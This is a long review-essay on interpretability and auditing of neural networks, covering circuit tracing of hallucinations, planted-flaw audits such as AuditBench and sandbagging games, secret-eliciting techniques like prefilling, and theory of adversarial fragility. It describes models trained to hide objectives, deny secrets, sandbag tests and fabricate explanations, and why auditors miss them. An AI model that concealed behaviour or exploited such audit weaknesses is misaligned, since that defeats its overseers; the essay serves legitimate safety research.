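*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest published attempt to trace circuits in a commercial language model. It examines Claude 3.5 Haiku and explains, among other things, why the model sometimes makes up facts, which it does even when no one is attacking it.

*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method, which resembles the feature tracing in the chess network Leela. A replacement model with 30 million features approximates the small networks inside Claude 3.5 Haiku's layers. Working on one prompt at a time, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows the most important links between active features. They then group similar features by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

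To study invented answers, researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model replied that it couldn't find a record of such a person. The attribution graph of this reply contained "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model answered "Basketball".

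Changing the features mostly had the expected effects. Switching on the "known answer" features made the model name an apparently random sport for Michael Batkin, and suppressing them sometimes made it sound unsure about Michael Jordan. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse to answer about Jordan, and many of the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

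They then studied a real mistake. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. For a less famous researcher, it answered that it didn't know. In the Karpathy case, several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model probably recognised the name and responded as if it therefore knew the answer.

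This explains a mistake that the researchers had already seen, but it also implies that the model should invent answers more often about people whose names it recognises but about whom it knows little than about people it has never encountered. Someone could test this without access to the weights by asking the model for the same kind of fact about hundreds of people, from famous to obscure, and checking whether made-up answers are most common for people in between. If the pattern appeared, the circuit would have yielded a derived prediction about a broad class of questions, and about an error that matters more to ordinary users than misplaced line breaks.

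Work on other models supports the first part of the explanation. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) had already used sparse autoencoders to find directions that detect whether a model recognises a person or thing. Changing these directions in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, affected whether it invented an answer. A later forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, examines the same model in English and Arabic. In Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet steering the recognition features still works as usual. This fits the idea that the features reflect familiarity, not whether the model's knowledge is correct, though a single wrong fact is weak evidence.

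### Using attribution graphs to look for new weaknesses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published cases from that quarter and call them a biased sample. When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the main mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, with further time for checking. At that pace, screening thousands of answers would be slow.

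A more basic difficulty is that each attribution graph describes a single prompt, which someone has to think of first. The graphs are therefore much better suited to explaining a failure than to finding one. They could still suggest derived predictions, as in the case of familiar names.

Researchers can also use the replacement model to start without a prompt, because it provides estimates of how features influence one another, averaged over many inputs. They could begin with the "known answer" features, list the names and topics that tend to activate them, and then question the original model about each to see where its confidence is misplaced. Lindsey and colleagues used these averaged estimates to study how the model recognises harmful requests, but not to search for invented answers in this way.

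Any such search would depend on reading the features correctly. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, an outside replication, shows how features can be misread even in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences about a war by giving an end year later than the start year. In the texts that activated it most, one influential feature responded just before the larger numbers in a list of dates, as a "greater than" feature should. But its direct effect on the output was to promote years ending in high numbers, almost regardless of the start year, so it could promote 62 after a start in 90, for example.

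Based on its label, this feature should help the model get such sentences right, but its direct effect alone would lead us to expect mistakes on late starting years. Goodfire suggests that these readings may differ because the direct effect is that of the feature in isolation, while many features act together in the full model. We would have to run the model on those years to find out whether it makes the mistake.

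## Controlled tests with planted flaws

The circuit studies can't show how many weaknesses they missed, because nobody has a full list of what a real model gets wrong. Researchers can get around this by planting a flaw themselves. One team trains a model to misbehave in a specific way and keeps the flaw secret while other people or AI agents search for it. Since the first team knows the answer, it can score every guess and compare searches with and without access to the model's internals. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists study in place of humans.

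### Triggers in image classifiers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 labels, by altering or relabelling a tiny share of the training images. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into an image, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as wood grain, applied to the whole image. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which could make the network label a photograph "cicada". The pasted pictures and styles produced the planted label in 82% to 100% of tests, and the objects in 31% to 43%.

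The team first tried 16 tools that highlight which parts of an image influenced the network's answer. The test images already contained a pasted trigger, so the tools only had to highlight it. Most did little or no better than an edge detector, a simple filter that does not use the network.

Nine other tools use the network's weights to generate pictures that push it towards a chosen wrong answer. For each tool, the researchers showed 100 people ten such pictures per trigger and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. No tool got people above 50% correct, and none worked in general for the style triggers. Pictures of what internal neurons respond to helped less than pictures generated for the wrong answer itself. The best tools came from research on attacking classifiers, and using them requires the weights but no understanding of how the network computes its answers.

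The best score was 49%, where random guessing would give 12.5%. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise a trigger, they recognised it about 42% of the time. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to beat the 49% score, and one entry did. Entrants also had to name four secret objects that triggered particular wrong answers. Two of the five entries named all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two named three, and one named only the spoon.

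One of the perfect entries, by Angus Nicolson, measured how strongly each word in a long list pushed the network towards the wrong answer:

sensitivity = *v* · ∇*y*

where *v* is the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the word, and ∇*y* shows how the score for the wrong answer changes with those activations. Nicolson did this for the altered network and an ordinary one, and kept the words with the largest difference. The other perfect entry also compared the altered network with a clean one. Someone looking for a natural weakness usually has no clean copy.

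The contests lacked an ordinary baseline for the object triggers, such as checking the network's mistakes on normal photographs. The planters relabelled about one training image in 1,500 for each object. At that rate, about 33 of the 50,000 images in the usual test set would contain a fork, and the network would label about ten of them "cicada". Anyone who looked through the images wrongly labelled "cicada" would probably have noticed the forks without seeing the network's weights. This method wouldn't find the pasted pictures or styles, because they don't occur in normal photographs.

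### Secrets and hidden objectives in language models

With language models, researchers usually plant a behaviour and then train the model not to admit to it. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking, getting high scores in training without doing what the developers intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. People can't repeat the test once they know the answer, so researchers later gave the same model to AI agents.

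*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared tools on three kinds of secret. One set of models gave hints about a word without saying it, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third behaved as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. The auditor, a smaller language model, was told what kind of secret to look for and got a single exchange with the model being audited, plus the output of one tool.

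When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the best technique was prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. Prefilling revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also did better than a plain exchange, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret, which leaves nothing in the activations to read. The tools helped more on ordinary questions, where the model had to use its secret. They mostly gave no benefit on the original models, so they were picking up something the training had added.

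All three groups of tools failed on the hidden word when the auditor asked for it directly. Training had suppressed that English word so strongly that prefilling worked much better in another language.

### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues extended such comparisons to 14 behaviours planted in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that display it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

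An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses, which counted as a success if at least one was right. It did this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set. The table shows its overall success with some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type of access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
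| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the technique. Without it, the three techniques scored about 35%, no better than ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues call the techniques black-box, but using them is closer to having grey-box access to a Go engine, because an auditor has to give the model text that would never appear in an ordinary chat.

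The white-box tools also included the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. With the milder training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate for models trained on documents from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, which also penalised confessions, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

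Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With ordinary chat, the agent noticed this in one of 16 runs on a document-trained version. With sparse autoencoders, it found features related to AI governance, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it noticed the scepticism in eight runs. But it did so in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 when prefilling with the helper.

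A tool can score low because the model it was tested on barely shows its planted flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3 14B before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen. Only seven passed, and the paper's own method worked on all of them. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, there may be little to find. Sheshadri and colleagues did confirm that all the Llama models showed their behaviours more than the original model, though some did so more strongly than others.

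### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal the right evidence without helping the agent. One planted behaviour was to pass impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for that behaviour.

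This can happen with black-box evidence too. One model becomes more and more cheerful during a conversation. Petri's reports described its rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook this for flattery and missed the behaviour.

The agent left some tools unused, and others misled it. It never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

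Because of these failures, AuditBench tests the investigator as well as the tools. A better agent might get more out of the same autoencoder, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. But better agents will also write better prompts, so it's unclear whether white-box tools would catch up.

### Decoders that answer questions about activations

Another way to help the investigator is to put the activations into words. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained a two-part system to do this. The work comes from Transluce, a research organisation. The first part, the encoder, compresses a list of activations *a* from one layer into

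*a*′ = *W*₂ · TopK(*W*₁*a* + *b*)

where *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* are learned. *W*₁*a* + *b* gives the strengths of 32,768 concepts, and TopK keeps the 16 largest and sets the rest to zero. The second part, the decoder, is a copy of the studied model (Llama 3.1 8B) with some extra trainable weights. It receives *a*′ and a question, and has to answer without seeing the original activations. The encoder never sees the question, so it has to pass on information that is useful for many questions.

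Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The decoder had to predict the next 16 tokens from the encoded activations of the previous 16, a task that needs no labels. They then trained the decoder on questions about the model's assumptions about its user, such as whether the user is married.

The decoder was tested on prompts that had tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions. For requests disguised as part of a dream, it identified the harmful action from the prompt's activations 50% of the time, while the other methods stayed below 30%. For another disguise, removing the decoder's 16-concept limit more than tripled its success rate, so the limit had discarded important information.

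In a second test, the researchers asked Llama for large prime numbers and slipped in the answer as a secret shortcut. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoder often revealed the shortcut, but it did best with no concept limit. LatentQA, an earlier decoder that reads activations directly, performed almost as well.

Finally, they added directions for 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to the activations. The decoder named the added concept far more often than LatentQA or Llama itself did. But an ordinary sparse autoencoder more often had a directly relevant feature among its closest matches.

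The black-box baseline in these tests was weak, because Huang and colleagues only asked Llama about itself. Prefilling, which worked well against models with secrets, might have narrowed the gap. The secret shortcut is also easy to detect from outside by removing it from the prompt and checking whether Llama still gets the answer, as the researchers did when they set up the test.

One of their examples is a natural weakness, Llama 3.1 8B's frequent claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical ideas the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates, so this explanation is well supported but came after the fact. It can be tested further by predicting new results from it. If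 dates cause the confusion, Llama should make fewer mistakes with decimals such as 9.47, since no month has 47 days.

Natural language autoencoders, a related tool, describe activations in free text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied these tools to 12 models trained to conceal a word, without retraining the tools for those models. The descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of the positions examined. A common objection is that such a tool may only be reconstructing the text the model is reading. This experiment is a poor test of that objection, because the hints in a conversation can be enough to guess the word.

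### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that finding planted triggers may be much easier than finding real bugs, because planting tends to create an unusually strong link between a trigger and a response. The best evidence for this worry in language models comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They took 33 models with planted facts or behaviours and ran 10,000 passages of unrelated web text through each model and its original. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

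*δ* = average of (*h*(altered) − *h*(original))

where *h* is the list of activations at a middle layer. They then translated *δ* into words, and also steered the model with it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, this produced words like "culinary" and text that read like a baking manual, even though the passages had nothing to do with cakes.

An AI agent that received these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts and no access to activations did so for 39%. The first agent got most of the details right for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

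Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always giving words about cakes a higher probability. When they removed the trace from three models, all three got worse at predicting the training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training to follow instructions left little or no trace. White-box tools that succeed on narrowly trained models may therefore do so largely because of how researchers planted the flaw.

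*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared this simple subtraction with activation oracles and natural language autoencoders on models trained on harmful advice. Subtraction did best on average, and all three did better than black-box questioning. That ranking may not hold for flaws that leave a fainter trace.

One remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. When Minder and colleagues used as much unrelated text as planted material, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for identifying only the general subject. The mixing also weakened the planted facts in some models. In an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box tools looked unrealistically good on the hidden-word models, and the team then added unrelated text to the training. In the published results, which include this change, the white-box tools still helped,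 but less than prefilling.

*Pando* (2026) plants simple decision rules in a model, for example about whether to buy a car, and tests whether an agent can predict the model's decisions on new cases. *Pando* concedes that this setting is artificial, but argues that methods that struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to succeed in harder, more realistic ones. This argument holds only if the artificial setting is easier in every way that matters.

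Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that narrow training had damaged the published *Pando* models, leaving them noticeably worse at ordinary conversation. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at identifying its planted rule. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their original knowledge. Clumsy planting can therefore make a flaw harder to detect from a model's internals as well as easier, and a tool that fails on a damaged model might do better on an undamaged one.

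To limit the damage, Wang, Bau and Wallace move the altered model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*) · *W*(original) + *q* · *W*(altered)

In one example, a medical model that chose overly aggressive treatment for young patients kept this bias at *q* = 0.8 and lost it at 0.6 and below. At intermediate values of *q*, a researcher can keep the flaw and recover some of what the training had damaged.

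They also planted biases about patients' age, gender and race in 163 medical models. Here too, black-box audits were more successful the more often a model mentioned the bias while reasoning aloud (a correlation of 0.79). All three white-box tools helped with the race bias, but steering made the results worse for the age bias.

The same is probably true of AuditBench. Half of its models learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The technique that has the model continue raw text did far better on these models than on the others, perhaps because it gets them to reproduce similar documents. So the black-box tools' lead may be as artificial as some of the white-box successes.

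None of these remedies addresses the biggest difference between planted flaws and a blind spot like KataGo's. Training adds a planted behaviour, but KataGo's weakness exists because it never learned to judge large circular groups properly. There is no hidden sentence about them to extract, and no earlier version without the weakness to compare it with. Researchers did compare KataGo's activations with those of repaired networks, but those networks existed only because an attack had already exposed the problem.

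In a closer test, a team would leave a chosen class of positions out of an engine's training, then ask auditors which class is missing. This would plant a gap instead of a habit. The team would still know the answer, so it could score the guesses just as easily.

### Auditors who know there is something to find

In most of these tests, the auditor knows that the model has a flaw. An AuditBench agent can make nine wrong accusations and still succeed. In practice, an auditor also has to recognise when a model is harmless.

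Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) answered this objection in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by including decoys. A red team prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test, and three harmless ones. The team could also give any of these models odd habits, such as switching languages, that didn't affect their scores. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging, using transcripts, prompts, and probes that look for signs of deception in activations.

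The blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Labeling all five models harmless would have been right for three of them.

The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues rate them as more effective than the black-box methods. But the decoys' odd habits also triggered the probes, and the team couldn't tell which warnings to trust. The team relied too heavily on transcripts, where the same habits looked suspicious. Like the AI agents, the human auditors had useful evidence but couldn't use it to reach a correct verdict.

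The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team's final score was still only two out of five. After the game, the researchers got promising results with sparse autoencoders. By then they knew which models were sandbagging, and they don't count these results as strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

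With five models and one blue team, the game can't give a reliable error rate. The red team was also trying to cause false alarms. Ordinary training isn't meant to cause them, but it does produce odd habits. Sheshadri and colleagues left Llama's existing quirks in place, and point out that agents may find real problems that nobody planted. An agent that reported one would have got no credit for it.

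## Theory: what an inspection of internals can miss

Tests with planted flaws show how today's tools perform on particular models, but better tools might do better. Theory gives some idea of the limits of inspection. One line of work suggests that how a network stores its features determines which small changes will fool it, which would greatly help inspection. Another shows that explanations fitted to ordinary inputs can fail on the inputs an attacker would look for.

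### Features that share space

Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A space with *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* directions at right angles to each other, so the extra features have to overlap. Most features are inactive on any given input, so the overlaps usually do little harm.

Three features in two dimensions make the simplest example. Point them 120 degrees apart:

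*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−½, √3/2), *d*₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The cosine of 120 degrees is −½, so pushing one feature by 1 changes the readings of the other two by −½. If the features have strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, the network reads the first one as

reading₁ = *f*₁ − ½*f*₂ − ½*f*₃

When only the first feature is active, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a network that sets negative readings to 0 gets exactly the right answer. But if all three features are active at strength 1, every reading is 0 and the network detects nothing. An attacker who can't change the first feature can therefore reduce its reading to 0 by activating the other two.

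The same formula gives the most efficient attack, which anyone who knows the directions can work out before trying any inputs. Suppose the attacker can change the three strengths by amounts whose squares add up to 1. Changing *f*₁ alone shifts its reading by 1, while changing all three in the proportions 1, −½, −½ shifts it by √1.5, or about 1.22. For features spread evenly over the space, this factor is the square root of the number of features per dimension, so it is about 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

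*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that such interference is a major cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to fool a network. The first of its four lines of evidence is theoretical. Interference would explain why the changes look like random noise, since an attack would work through many features unrelated to its target. It would also explain why training a network to resist attacks tends to make it less accurate, because giving up superposition means storing fewer features.

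The next two lines come from toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these, varying how often the features were active. Networks with rarer features packed in more of them. Small attacks then did more damage, except that the damage dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs. They also reversed the experiment by training networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension, and the average overlap between features was about half as large.

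The fourth line concerns ResNet18, an image classifier whose true features nobody knows. Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy for superposition. Versions of ResNet18 trained to resist stronger attacks had lower reconstruction error with the same number of active features. Attacked images also activated more features. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, though a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

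The toy results are convincing because the researchers could control superposition directly. Nobody can do that in a real network, so the claim that superposition is the main cause there remains a conjecture. The autoencoder's error is also an uncertain proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis can't think of anything except less superposition that would lower the error, but a robust network might use fewer of its available dimensions, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) calls it an open question whether networks suppress interference or use it.

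Even if the conjecture is right, it may not help much with blind spots like KataGo's. A large circular group is not a slight alteration of a normal board, and the leading explanation is that KataGo counts in a way that fails on rings. The conjecture better fits the case where adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale made the model label it a shark, since one feature responded to both stitching and teeth. For tiny changes to an image, a standard gradient attack finds a good direction without any knowledge of the features.

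### Explanations that hold on ordinary inputs

Feature-based explanations usually describe a stand-in for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder (which imitates the small network inside a layer). Researchers train the stand-in to match the model on average over ordinary text. A large error on a rare class of inputs barely affects that average, just as it barely affects a probe's score.

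Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these explanations are in five families of small open models. They took Wikipedia sentences that each contained a word with several meanings and paraphrased the text before that word. The mildest paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, and in the strongest, a language model rewrote the sentence. They recorded the activations at the chosen word for every version and found the smallest box that contained them all. Then they searched the box for the point that most changed the stand-in's 20 strongest features.

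The overlap between the old and new sets of 20 features is the number they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Averaged over layers, the overlap for GPT-2's autoencoder was 0.37 when one word was replaced with a synonym and 0.13 when the sentence was rewritten, or roughly 11 and 5 shared features. Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder had higher overlaps of 0.78 and 0.54.

In the paper's opening example, the features that would have alerted an auditor to a harmful request disappear. But the search can stop at points that no actual sentence produces, so the example shows that the explanation is fragile near the request without showing that someone can write a text that exploits this. Some changes in the features may also be correct, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases.

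The paper's formal part asks when an auditor could rely on a stand-in throughout a box. If *M* is the computation in the model and *R* is the stand-in's version of it, the condition is

|*M*(*h*) − *R*(*h*)| ≤ *δ* in every coordinate, for every point *h* in the box

Ladner and Althoff's main theorem states that their algorithm is sound, meaning that if it certifies a value of *δ*, no point in the box has a larger error. The algorithm finds the lowest and highest value each feature can take in the box, replaces the curved parts of both computations with straight lines plus a margin of error, and bounds the difference between the two computations. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of features, so it can handle a dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama 3.2 1B. Ladner and Althoff used the proof language Lean to check the key steps by computer.

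The theorem covers one layer at a time and requires a box with sides parallel to the axes. The researchers also build the box from the paraphrases they tried, so another paraphrase could fall outside it.

To certify an interpretation, an auditor needs guarantees of both a small *δ* and stable features. The algorithm can also certify stability. A feature is sure to remain in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can ever reach its lowest value. Stability alone isn't enough, because a stand-in that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable but useless to an auditor.

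In GPT-2, the errors grew in later layers. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with the certificate in mind cut the certified bound by about 90%. The median bound was still around 50, even though no activation in a typical box moved more than about 0.7 from the centre. Only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to survive. Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to GPT-2's own fragility. To certify a whole model, they would have to show that each block maps everything in its box into the next block's box. They haven't done this yet, and the layer 6 boxes are still about five times too small.

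Attention heads can be fragile in the same way. *Interpretability in the Wild* labelled two heads in GPT-2 small as detectors of repeated words. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether each head would keep attending to the same token under every change to the model's input embeddings up to a given size. At the smallest size they tried, they could certify one head on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one. At four times that size, both heads failed. These changes are far smaller than swapping a word. Even with no change, the weaker head attended to the repeated name in only 36 of the 60 sentences, so testing on ordinary sentences would also have shown a difference between the heads, though a less sharp one.

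### Looking for what isn't there

A stand-in can match the model closely and still lack the feature an auditor needs. Ladner and Althoff point out that a dictionary that is too small may never represent an unsafe feature.

A concept probe only finds what its designer names. A sparse autoencoder needs no names, but it has a limited number of features to assign, and training favours those that reduce its average error most. A feature that is active with strength *s* on a share *p* of the inputs can reduce the average squared error by about

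*p* · *s*²

so a feature a hundred times rarer than another has to be ten times as strong to be worth as much. If it isn't, the autoencoder leaves it in the remainder, the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct.

The part of a model's activations that a reconstruction misses can be large. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies crosscoders, which use one set of features for many layers, on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Putting the reconstructed activations back into the model recovered over 90% of the lost performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

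An auditor can at least look for inputs with an unusually large remainder. Ladner and Althoff suggest that if the remainder stays large despite further training, the dictionary probably has too few features. A large remainder shows that the dictionary is missing something but doesn't identify what, and most of what is missing may be harmless.

A concept that the model never learned leaves no trace in an autoencoder's reconstruction error. If a Go engine has almost the same activations for a doomed ring of stones as for a safe one, an autoencoder could reconstruct both perfectly. By contrast, when a chess network computes the right move and then overrides it, its activations contain evidence of that move.

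### Proofs that cover every input

A proof can rule out failures that nobody has thought of. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to build proofs from an explanation of how a network works. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down, then copies what it attends to.

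The network has 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can run it on all of them. An explanation of how the network works allows a shorter proof than checking every input. For example, if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to allow for the worst case.

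| Method of proof | Calculations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the parts, using the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs lose accuracy mainly because small unexplained errors add up. In the real network these errors mostly cancel out, but Gross and colleagues did not know why, so they had to assume that all the errors pushed in the same harmful direction. They suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation, which would be a serious obstacle in deep networks.

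A proven accuracy of 95.3% still allows for a blind spot, because the proof could not certify the other 4.7% of the sequences, or nearly 800,000. The network gets about 13,000 sequences wrong on average, all of them among the uncertified ones. As a detector, the proof would flag about 60 sequences for each real mistake but miss no mistakes, a guarantee that probes and feature dictionaries don't offer.

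The explanation can also narrow the search for failures. Gross and colleagues found from the weights that copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7. The network could therefore fail when all four numbers are that small, which leaves only 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences to test. They used this finding to argue that copying works almost everywhere, but the same reasoning could be used to predict failures in advance.

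Later work has extended the approach, but not far beyond toy models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains a type of layer that earlier accounts of networks doing clock arithmetic left unexplained. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tested an explanation on many small networks trained on algebra. Many of the networks for which the researchers could not prove a bound turned out not to work as the explanation said. A failed proof can therefore reveal that an explanation is wrong before anyone relies on it.

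*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tries to derive proofs from a crosscoder so that people don't have to write each one by hand. The resulting bounds are informative within a single layer of one type but too loose to be useful for the full 33-million-parameter model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a region of inputs, but such a circuit would also reproduce the model's mistakes in that region.

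A proof can also show that a model fails. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) wrote an algorithm that can prove that a given string makes a model ignore any text that follows it, up to a chosen length. They tested it on a single-layer transformer.

### One failure against all of them

Without such proofs, a defender has to find weaknesses one by one, while an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. If a model has 20 exploitable weaknesses and an inspection has a 90% chance of catching each, independently of the others, the chance of catching all 20 is

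0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

and on average two remain. Real weaknesses aren't independent, and this can work in the defender's favour. Someone who understands one cause can find many cases at once, as with badly trained tokens. Defenders who test only from outside have the same problem of coverage, so the asymmetry is no reason to prefer attacks to inspection.

Inspection might even have an advantage where searching for examples is hopeless. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. An attacker searching for such an input would fail. Yet anyone who understands what the model computes can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer either.)

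They compared the two approaches on language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice, for tokens where this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. One approach searched for inputs that produced the token and corrected for having searched. The other split the final activations from each of *n* ordinary inputs into two parts, *u* and *v*, and recombined them:

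estimate = (number of pairs *i*, *j* for which *uᵢ* + *vⱼ* produces the token) / *n*²

Pairing the two parts across 65,536 inputs gives over four billion combinations, enough to detect very rare outputs without finding a real input that causes one. The method is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

Searching gave better estimates in these experiments. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up on the same models, found that searches often turned up no example of the rarest outputs and so put their probability at zero. The paper's method starts from typical activations and moves in small steps towards those that would produce the token, multiplying the probabilities of the steps. When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on two of the three models and tied on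 the third. When the scoring penalised underestimates more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. The paper's method depends on an assumed distribution of activations, and some of its worst underestimates came from errors in that assumption.

These estimates apply to a chosen distribution of inputs, but an attacker doesn't draw inputs from it. Large circular groups are very rare in natural Go games, yet the trained opponent usually beat KataGo with them. To address this, Wu and Hilton propose choosing a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability, but this makes the failures even rarer and their probability harder to estimate.

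A developer also can't tell from an estimate which inputs to fix. Wu and Hilton suggest training the model to lower the estimate directly, which would not require finding those inputs. But if the estimate rests on a wrong assumption about the activations, this training could lower the estimate without removing the weakness.

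## Cost, access and use before release

Inspecting a large model takes computing power and expert time, and only people with access to its weights can do it. For the strongest language models, that usually means the company that built them. Whether inspection can reveal blind spots before attackers find them therefore depends partly on how much it costs and partly on what developers do with their access before release.

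### The price of a tool and the price of a question

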